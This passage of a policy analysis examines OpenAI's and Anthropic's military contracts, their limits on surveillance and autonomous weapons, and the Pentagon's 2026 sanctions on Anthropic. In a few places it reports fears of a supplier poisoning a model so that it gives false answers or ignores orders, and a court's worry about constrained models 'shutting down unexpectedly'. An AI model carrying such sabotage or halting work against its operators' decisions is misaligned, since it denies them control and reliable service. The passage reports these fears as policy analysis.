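The statement did not change the usage policy, but OpenAI was now openly seeking national-security work and had a formal process for choosing it, run by its product-policy and national-security teams. The teams were to check each proposal against democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. These values are too general for an outsider to predict which proposals would fail.

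Six weeks later, on December 4, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms maker, to improve systems that defend American and allied forces against drones. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats so that the systems could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it the company's most significant move into defence so far.

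Shooting down an attacking drone is one of the easier military uses to justify, and it could save soldiers' lives. But it also destroys property, and Felix had said in January that the military could not use OpenAI's technology for that. The press release, carried in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), also included "legacy manned platforms", meaning older aircraft with people in them, in the threat, although the partnership focused on drones. The rules as OpenAI had described them made no exception for defence. In practice, the company had begun to judge military work by its purpose, while its published rule was still about the harm done.

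In June 2025 OpenAI grouped its government work under the name OpenAI for Government and announced its Pentagon prototype contract. It also began offering custom national-security models to a few government customers. OpenAI (2025) described the Pentagon work mostly as administration, such as improving healthcare for service members and analysing purchasing data, along with cyber defence. It added that every use had to follow its usage policies. But Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported that the contract also covered frontline warfighting.

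That October the company issued a single policy for all its products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. The examples Felix gave in 2024 had not included buying weapons, so the written rule had become stricter. At the time, OpenAI held a contract to build prototypes for the Pentagon, which buys and uses weapons.

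### The agreement of February 2026

The 2025 contract did not put OpenAI's models on classified networks because, the company later said, its safeguards were not ready. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI began negotiating a classified agreement on Wednesday, February 25, 2026, and signed it that Friday. Hours before the signing, Hegseth had moved to punish Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman had publicly supported those limits.

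On Saturday OpenAI published three red lines and two paragraphs of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It gave two reasons for signing: the military needed strong AI because potential adversaries were adopting it, and OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms.

| Red line as OpenAI announced it | What the published contract rules out |
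|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing surveillance law |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules |

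The red lines are unconditional, but each contract clause depends on rules outside the contract and follows a general permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes". In her analysis for Washington Technology, the procurement scholar Tillipman read the published text as giving OpenAI no independent right to forbid a lawful use. She still saw some value in the wording. OpenAI generally could not sue the government for violating other people's constitutional rights, but if the contract repeats those protections, a violation may also be a breach of contract.

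The weapons clause depends heavily on Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national-security law, pointed out that the directive does not define "appropriate". The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing weapons, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. An analysis in Lawfare concluded that the public could not judge how the freeze on laws and policies worked without seeing the whole agreement.

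#### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI relied less on these clauses than on how it would supply the model. The model runs in the cloud and receives requests from the military's software, so nobody installs it on a drone or a missile. OpenAI argued that the agreement therefore could not lead to a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon needs a model on board.

Astral Codex Ten's contributors disagreed, because a model in the cloud could steer a drone over a data link just as a human pilot does. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an OpenAI researcher's personal view of the deal, gives the best reply. Armies want autonomous drones mainly because they keep working when the enemy jams the signal, and a drone that depends on a distant data centre would lose that advantage. A large general-purpose model is also badly suited to steering a weapon.

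The reply is persuasive for small drones on a contested battlefield, but less so where nobody is jamming signals. It also doesn't apply to choosing targets, which mostly involves analysing information and suits a cloud model well. The researcher accepted that the military might eventually use OpenAI's models to help people select targets, and called this "a very heavy burden".

#### Control of the safety systems

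OpenAI also said it kept "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the filters and other protections that run alongside the model, and that it would not supply a model with its "guardrails off". If the company has this power, it is probably the most valuable protection in the deal, because a filter can block even a lawful request. OpenAI said other laboratories, by contrast, relied mainly on usage policies. But thezvi reported that Anthropic's Claude Gov also came with model refusals, monitoring filters and company engineers, although a court later found that the monitoring could not block requests.

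OpenAI published no clause giving it full discretion over its filters, and it is unclear how such a clause would fit with "all lawful purposes". According to thezvi, both sides in Anthropic's negotiations cared about that phrase because they believed it would make it illegal to build filters that refused lawful requests. They may have been wrong about the law, but OpenAI had agreed to the same phrase.

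Documents released in September included a version of the contract in which the military sought a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted that version. OpenAI said that the Pentagon had released an early draft by mistake, and that the Pentagon had removed the clause after OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the released version was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI may well be right about the final text, but the request shows that the Pentagon wanted fewer of the refusals on which OpenAI's assurances depend.

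The February 27 contract also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely, according to Biddle's broader account of the contracts. The redacted section may contain the powers that OpenAI described. Biddle found no such section in the papers for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released their classified agreements.

OpenAI said its engineers were another safeguard. Under the contract, they help the military install and use the system, and they can work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. Engineers that close to operations might notice abuse, but they might find it hard to report because they would be bound by secrecy and working for the customer's success. The expert whom Astral Codex Ten's contributors consulted doubted that the Pentagon would keep the engineers meaningfully involved in sensitive work.

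OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations found this strange, given what had just happened. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, she observed that Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away.

### A flat ban and a limit tied to existing law

Location data is an example of what OpenAI gave up by tying its limits to the law. Many phone apps record where people go, and data brokers sell the records to buyers including government agencies. If the Pentagon bought such records along with travel bookings, an analyst could ask the model who went to a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, used this query as an example when he examined OpenAI's contract.

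A flat ban might read, "The model may not analyse bulk data about Americans' movements." To apply it, OpenAI would only need to know what an analyst had asked the model to do. A request for that analysis would break the rule even if Congress, the courts and the Pentagon's lawyers all thought it was legal.

Under the clauses OpenAI published on February 28, the same search would probably have been allowed. The clauses required a lawful purpose, and American agencies can generally analyse data they have bought without asking a court. A 2018 Supreme Court decision protects some phone-location records, but the law on much of what brokers sell remains unclear. The contract restricted only monitoring of "private information", which may not include records that anyone can buy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that this wording would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for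 grabs". The contract also barred monitoring only if it was "unconstrained". The digital-rights group EFF asked what that meant and who would decide. If an internal Pentagon procedure counts as a constraint, almost any organised search would be allowed.

So the clause would have added little to the law, and its meaning would have depended largely on the government's own lawyers. It could also weaken without a contract amendment if Congress or the courts allowed more surveillance.

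The law is permissive partly because this kind of search used to be impractical. Astral Codex Ten argues that cost was the main protection, since no agency had enough staff to read millions of people's messages or piece together their movements. A language model can do much of that work cheaply, so a company that supplies one has a reason to set its own limit, at least until Congress reconsiders the rules.

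There is also a serious argument for tying the limit to the law. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and a flat ban can block useful work as well as abuse. The ban above, for instance, might stop an analyst who has a judge's approval from using the same records to trace a foreign spy. OpenAI appealed to this argument when it wrote that AI companies needed to work closely with "the democratic process". But it had also told the public that it had a red line against mass domestic surveillance, and most readers would take that to mean more than a promise to obey the law.

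### The amendments and a resignation

The deal quickly drew criticism. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reported that Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X and admitted that the "optics don't look good". Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, also reported calls from staff for independent lawyers to read the full contract.

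On March 2, Altman told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement. He said the company had been trying to prevent a worse outcome, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had already gone back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for the negotiations, to rework the terms.

The new language barred anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It stated that the Pentagon understood this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially bought personal data. OpenAI said the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would not use its services without a new agreement.

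On an ordinary reading, the amendment prohibited the Tulsa search. Carson, whose comments thezvi reproduced, thought it was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, because it went beyond existing law. But he also imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around it. The amendment cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which defines surveillance in terms of intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that analysing purchased records isn't surveillance. The lawyer could also argue that a single search isn't "tracking" or "monitoring", if those words imply watching someone over time. The amendment's phrase "the Department understands" is also weaker than "this contract prohibits".

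The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. American agencies may keep large amounts of data about Americans that they collect incidentally while spying on foreigners, and the government does not consider this intentional surveillance of Americans.

Carson's lawyer is a worst case, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the surveillance wording "a significant improvement". Excluding the intelligence agencies may matter more than the new definitions, because it is much easier to tell whether an agency has access to a system than whether a search counts as monitoring. However, the two sentences OpenAI published don't mention those agencies, and the public has only the company's account of what the Pentagon agreed to.

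The episode also shows that pressure could still change a contract. OpenAI's critics won new wording within three days, while Google's employees won no concessions that April. OpenAI had announced its deal and published part of it, so critics had specific words to object to, whereas Google's staff had no published text.

But the amendments did not address autonomous weapons. On March 7 Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. Early reports called her the company's robotics chief, but The Decoder (2026) later corrected this, noting that other people led the robotics and consumer-hardware divisions. She accepted that AI had an important role in national security but, as Oreskovic (2026) reported, objected that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had needed more thought than OpenAI gave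 them. Altman had already made a similar admission about haste.

### The principles of July 2026

OpenAI published a fuller set of rules on July 8, four months after the dispute. It had held listening sessions with staff and hired David Kris, a national-security expert, to help run the process and give independent advice. The new rules also cover OpenAI's existing Pentagon work, according to its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026).

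In the principles, OpenAI attributed its new approach to "changes in AI capabilities, safeguards, and the global threat environment". All three had changed since 2024. Models were far more capable, and OpenAI had argued in February that its safeguards were now good enough for classified work. It said less about the threat. It warned that authoritarian states might gain advanced AI while the United States and its allies went without it, but it did not explain what had happened since 2024 to make particular military uses acceptable. OpenAI said it was publishing the principles as it expanded its work on cyber defence and biosecurity. That work is a good reason to cooperate with governments, but it doesn't require a company to support offensive operations.

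The principles do allow such operations. OpenAI argued that offence and defence are hard to separate in practice, and it ruled out neither. It also declined to rule out targeting, though it promised "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate much of that process. What it will not support falls into four groups:

- mass domestic surveillance;
- high-stakes decisions about people without appropriate human judgment;
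- the use of force without appropriate human judgment;
- attempts to evade the law or oversight, including help with war crimes.

Some of these limits go further than the published contract. A model must not decide by itself that someone meets the legal standard for arrest or surveillance, even when the law doesn't require a human to decide. OpenAI also wants human control to be "meaningful in practice", so its reviewers must ask whether the people supervising a system have the time and understanding to overrule it.

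The rule on weapons is looser than the red line OpenAI announced in February, which was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". Under the July principles, appropriate judgment does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the kind of target, the area, the duration and other limits. A commander could, for example, authorise drones to attack tanks in a certain valley for two hours and let them choose which tanks. Most people would call that an autonomous weapon. OpenAI says its February restrictions are "consistent with" the principles, which is true in the sense that a contract can be stricter than a company's general rules, but a future contract would not have to be.

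The surveillance rule is harder to apply. It covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis, so a search of purchased location data might be acceptable if the agency had authorised it and set some limits. The principles also forbid inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them. The Tulsa search could reveal people's religion, but it would break this rule only if the government then used the information against them. OpenAI would need to know what happened after the model answered, and the principles say that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited".

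OpenAI relies on public institutions for oversight. It supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promises $5 million in training, technical support and credits for government oversight bodies. This could help if inspectors and legislators use the tools well. But those officials enforce the law, so they would have no obvious reason to stop a lawful use that OpenAI had promised not to support.

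OpenAI has since written the principles into its rules for customers. The usage policy that took effect on November 20, 2026 still forbids using OpenAI's services to develop, buy or use weapons, but the company can now grant approved partners exceptions case by case. National-security customers need OpenAI's approval and must follow the principles on surveillance, human judgment and evasion of the law.

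The principles bind OpenAI much less firmly. They commit it to reviewing proposals and refusing certain uses, but outsiders have no way to enforce those refusals. OpenAI can also revise the principles as technology and experience change. It expects its decisions to clarify the rules over time, like "case law". It has promised to share these decisions within the company, subject to secrecy rules, but has not promised to publish them.

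## Anthropic: exceptions for government users and two limits it kept

Until it refused the Pentagon in February 2026, Anthropic had moved in the same direction as Google and OpenAI. From mid-2024 it relaxed its rules for government customers several times, and in its last negotiations with the Pentagon it offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It kept only its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

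### The first exceptions

Anthropic kept a strict general policy and wrote exceptions into its contracts with particular agencies, whereas Google and OpenAI rewrote rules that applied to all their customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets it adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", but only if it judges that the contract's limits and safeguards are good enough. So an agency needed Anthropic's agreement as well as a lawful purpose, a condition the Pentagon later rejected.

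Anthropic announced the first exceptions in mid-2024, when it put two Claude models on Amazon's cloud services for intelligence agencies and other government users. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Its bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied. Anthropic presented government work as a public service, and its other examples included speeding up document review and coordinating disaster relief. The announcement did not mention China or a race between democracies and autocracies.

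In November 2024 Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to bring Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, which would use it inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. This gave Anthropic a quick route into secure government systems but put another company between Anthropic and the people using its model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it was the Pentagon's "platform partners" that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for military work. To find out how soldiers had used Claude, Anthropic had to ask one of those firms, and one such question in early 2026 did a lot of damage.

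### Claude Gov and the looser rules of 2025

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national-security customers, in March 2025, three months before the company announced it. The commercial version may refuse to work with classified material. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle such material better, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its lawsuits against the government. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026, Claude was the only large language model authorised to run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

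The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's limits throughout this period. Its security agency spent 18 months vetting the company and then gave it a Top Secret clearance while both limits were in force. The limits caused some friction over domestic policing and surveillance. Gizmodo described Anthropic's surveillance policy as broader than its competitors', with fewer exceptions. OpenAI, for example, restricted only "unauthorized" monitoring of individuals, which might allow legal monitoring.

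In October 2025 Anthropic was planning to loosen its rules for government users again, according to a source cited in Axios' *Anthropic plans national security expansion* (2025). Claude Gov customers would be able to use Claude to carry out cyber operations with a human in the loop. Previously they could use it only for tasks such as analysing cyber threats. Claude would also make recommendations based on foreign intelligence, help write war games and military training materials, and be available in test environments where agencies could explore future uses.

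| Use | Mid-2024 exceptions | Government policy by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Collecting intelligence | No exception announced | Some kinds allowed |
| Offensive cyber operations | Ban on malicious cyber operations kept | Allowed |
| Weapons | Design and use barred | "Lethal" and "kinetic" uses barred, according to Fortune |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Barred | Barred |
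| Lethal autonomous warfare | Barred | Barred |

The most striking change was on cyber operations. In September 2025, Anthropic added a section to its general policy listing the kinds of hacking it prohibited, because models that could act on their own had made large-scale attacks easier (Anthropic, 2025). Within months, its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. The two decisions are compatible if Anthropic trusted the Pentagon more than its other customers, but they show that it was willing to let a government do things it considered too dangerous for the public.

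Axios' source said Anthropic had been considering the changes for months, as AI models became more capable and reliable. By October, the Pentagon was also demanding far looser terms, and the Trump administration was pressing agencies to adopt AI. The public evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the changes.

### The talks with the Pentagon

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts he had inherited. Anthropic's contained "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", he told Pirate Wires (2026). One term barred the Pentagon from using Claude to plan kinetic strikes (physical attacks, such as those with missiles or bombs). Michael thought the contract suited an insurance company better than an army. He blamed Biden's officials for it, but Senator Warren's office pointed out in a letter to Hegseth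 that the Pentagon had also accepted the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in July 2025, when Hegseth was in charge.

When the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" that September, Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The court's order doesn't list everything Anthropic conceded, but the ban on planning strikes was presumably included, since Anthropic later insisted only on those two limits.

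#### The missile question

On December 4, Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. According to Michael, Anthropic said this might deserve an exception but the Pentagon should call each time it needed one. Anthropic called his account "patently false". Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm it, and later repeated the claim in a sworn declaration.

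Nobody has published a recording or transcript, so it is hard to know who is right. The disagreement matters because a supplier that grants exceptions by phone has very different powers from one that sets a fixed rule. With a fixed rule, the Pentagon knows months ahead that it needs another system for a certain task. If it has to call for an exception, an executive in San Francisco could be deciding whether to permit a defence while missiles are in the air. Anthropic may have meant the offer of exceptions as a concession, but to Michael it looked like a demand for control.

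#### The question about the Maduro raid

Michael thought the real "trigger point" came after US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that used Palantir's software and, through it, Claude. An Anthropic executive then asked someone at Palantir how the military had used the model. Michael said the executive was seeking classified information and had implied that Anthropic might withdraw its software if it disapproved. Anthropic denied this and said it had only routine technical discussions with its partners.

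The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral. Michael also identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use in question, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Still, an ambiguous question about a secret raid understandably alarmed officials. Anthropic can't observe what the Pentagon does with Claude, so asking was one of the few ways it could check whether the Pentagon was respecting its limits.

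#### The last six weeks

In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote to Amodei, hoping Amodei had a "revised POV". Amodei restated his limits in an email on January 15, explaining that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and offering "one more chance to align on core principles". It also reports that Michael's financial disclosures showed he had held stock in xAI, an Anthropic rival. His account therefore deserves some caution, although he and Hegseth made the same demand of every supplier.

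The two sides also argued over wording. In a February 15 email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". The Pentagon was willing to promise human oversight and the ability to override or disable an AI system, but only "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this qualifier would leave the promise with little force, because the Pentagon could decide that no override was appropriate.

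According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, Anthropic and the Pentagon had probably found acceptable wording on autonomous weapons, and data about Americans was the harder problem. Anthropic offered to let the Pentagon use Claude for work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act if Claude didn't have to analyse large amounts of public and commercial data about Americans. The Pentagon was willing to compromise on other points but insisted on that analysis.

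If this account is right, it is puzzling that within days, according to OpenAI, the Pentagon accepted an amendment against tracking Americans with commercially bought data. The amendment has gaps but covers much of what Anthropic was asking for. The Pentagon may have accepted it because OpenAI had already agreed to allow "all lawful purposes" and presented the new limit as a reading of existing law, while Anthropic was claiming a right to forbid something lawful. Personal distrust may also have contributed.

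At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. On February 26 Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede".

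### Why Anthropic kept the two limits

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that current models make too many mistakes. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, an offer the Pentagon did not accept. In its brief, Anthropic emphasised that an error could kill American soldiers or civilians.

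This limit could therefore be temporary. If tests showed that a model could identify targets as accurately as trained soldiers, even under enemy deception, Anthropic would lose its main reason for refusing. Amodei also wanted "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", so accuracy alone might not satisfy him. But unlike many opponents of autonomous weapons, he did not argue that it is always wrong for a machine to decide to kill. Anthropic already relaxes its rules as models improve, and it might well relax this one too.

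Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance mostly on moral grounds, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". He was worried about AI analysis of commercially bought data, and his objection grows stronger as better models make that analysis easier and cheaper. Anthropic might no longer need the limit if Congress outlawed such surveillance, since a contract for lawful uses would then exclude it. If Congress approved it instead, his appeal to democratic values would still give Anthropic a reason to refuse.

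In private, Anthropic described the surveillance limit in more technical terms. Amodei told Michael that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", and the company's brief argues that Claude was "not safe for either use". This argument was easier for the Pentagon to accept, because a supplier has an obvious right to warn customers about defects. But it was also weaker, because the Pentagon could answer it by testing Claude and fixing the problem, and Anthropic would still have objected to a system that collected exactly what its user intended.

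Michael thought the surveillance concern was a "red herring" and said domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's business. He also found it hypocritical for an AI company that scrapes the internet and buys databases to object when the government does something similar. There is some truth in the comparison, but an AI company can't arrest the people whose data it trains on. If the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, it would have lost little by agreeing not to do it.

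### Should a supplier have a veto?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Michael's view that the government should have the final say on how it uses the technology. A person can hold this view without trusting Hegseth or Trump. If Anthropic can forbid the use of its technology in autonomous weapons, another company could forbid the use of its software in defending Taiwan, and a third could object to nuclear deterrence. Commanders would then have to plan around their suppliers' moral objections.

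Michael also argued that nobody can write the necessary exceptions in advance. He described hundreds of drones attacking a sleeping base, too many for people to fight off, and Anthropic agreed to an exception for that case. He then raised Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, which might have 90 seconds to tell a warhead from a decoy and shoot it down. He said that Anthropic was open to that as well, but that he could not think of every case for a department of three million people. An exception for all defensive weapons would not have satisfied him, because he saw no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

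The Pentagon's dependence on Claude made the problem more serious, because no other model ran on its classified networks and it could not quickly replace Claude if Anthropic withdrew it. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael worried a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it gave false answers or ignored orders. Lawfare doubted that Hegseth's sanctions were legal, but accepted that Claude raised concerns about the reliability of a supplier. In September 2026 a federal appeals court found the Pentagon's fear reasonable, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A district court had rejected a similar case against the company the month before.

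These are good reasons not to let a supplier interfere with a military operation, but they don't show that a supplier must sell every lawful use of its product. Anthropic had no technical means of stopping Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Amodei also acknowledged that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch. Declining a job in advance is different from vetoing an operation, and the Pentagon can plan for it. The difference would matter less if Claude had no substitute, but Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers.

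The worry about sabotage is harder to dismiss completely, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and concedes in its brief that it can influence a model before the Pentagon deploys it. The government's tests of each version might miss a subtle flaw, but that risk exists with every AI supplier. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly, and refusing publicly does seem a poor way to prepare for secret sabotage.

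The argument for deferring to elected officials also has a weakness. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen, who runs a technology-policy programme at Oxford, notes that existing law leaves large gaps on both autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. Under an "all lawful uses" term, officials would settle many questions that legislators had never considered. Rosen thinks contracts are a poor substitute for law, and she doesn't conclude that companies should settle these questions instead. She is right that a limit in one company's contract disappears when the government changes supplier.

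The Pentagon's argument is stronger against the weapons limit than against the surveillance limit. Deciding how to destroy an incoming missile is a military matter, and a general probably knows more about it than an AI company does. Mass surveillance of Americans is more about the government's power over the people who are supposed to control it than about how to fight a war, so the fact that they elected it is a weaker reason to let officials decide.

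### National security as a reason to serve and to refuse

After 2024, Anthropic's public case for working with the military shifted from diplomacy and public service to the contest between states. Amodei opened his February 2026 statement by stressing the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He listed what Anthropic had done for that cause, including giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also said the Pentagon already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

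He then used the same contest to defend the limits. He reasoned that if military AI is meant to protect democracy from autocracy, a democracy defeats that purpose when it uses AI to watch its own citizens as an autocracy would. In an essay that January, he had called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". He defended the weapons limit partly as a way to protect American troops from an unreliable product. Hegseth also claimed to be protecting the troops when he accused Anthropic of putting "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives".

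The national-security framing affected which limits Anthropic could easily defend, but it did not determine what the company would do. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reports that some officials believed Anthropic was a big reason the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for defence. That made Claude more valuable to the Pentagon, but it also made a refusal look more damaging. A company that calls military AI existential can't easily object to military power as such, and Anthropic objected instead to unreliable weapons and to a threat against American democracy.

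People outside the United States got much less protection. Rosen points out that Anthropic's limits, like OpenAI's, did not prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners, and Amodei explicitly supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The weapons limit also allowed Claude to help people choose targets. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in its bombardment of Iran, even after Hegseth's ban. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude was used in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

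## The Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic and the court rulings

After Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026, the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and from every company that sells to the military, though Hegseth could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier. A district court struck down most of those measures in August. In September an appeals court upheld a separate designation, which keeps Claude out of Pentagon work.

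### The orders of February 27 and the following week

President Trump acted first. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, he ordered every federal agency in a Truth Social post to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, reproduced the post in her ruling.

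Hegseth followed with a post on X a little over an hour later. He told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails, and might have forced Amazon to choose between doing business with the Pentagon and hosting Claude. Yet Hegseth also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

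Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Within days, the Treasury announced that it was dropping Claude, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. The agencies were acting on a social media post, and *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, noted that there were no government-wide instructions for carrying it out.

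The government completed the legal paperwork afterwards. On Monday, March 2, Michael finished a four-page memo that Lin described as the government's entire rationale. Hegseth signed the formal findings the next day, and on March 4 Anthropic received two letters designating it under two laws. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. Lin dates the order to March 5, but *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny, dates it to March 6.

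### One label under two laws

Two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, let officials bypass normal purchasing rules to keep dangerous technology out of government systems. Congress passed the first in 2010, when it worried that hostile parties could tamper with computer equipment along a global supply chain. The second dates from 2018 and is broader.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
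|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National-security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Warning to the supplier | The law doesn't require one, but the Secretary must notify Congress | The agency must give one first, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
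| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Under either law, the Secretary must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law supports the ban that Hegseth announced on X. A designation can keep a company's products out of certain government work, including work by subcontractors, but it can't stop a contractor from using Claude in the rest of its business. Just Security, a legal website, made this point about § 3252. The government eventually conceded to Lin that the ban had no basis in law, but declined to withdraw it.

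Hegseth also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, which struck Lin as inconsistent with treating the company as a danger. The two threats are partly compatible, because a supplier's limits are most worrying when the customer can't do without the product. But if Hegseth really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its model, it would have been strange to consider forcing the company to keep supplying it.

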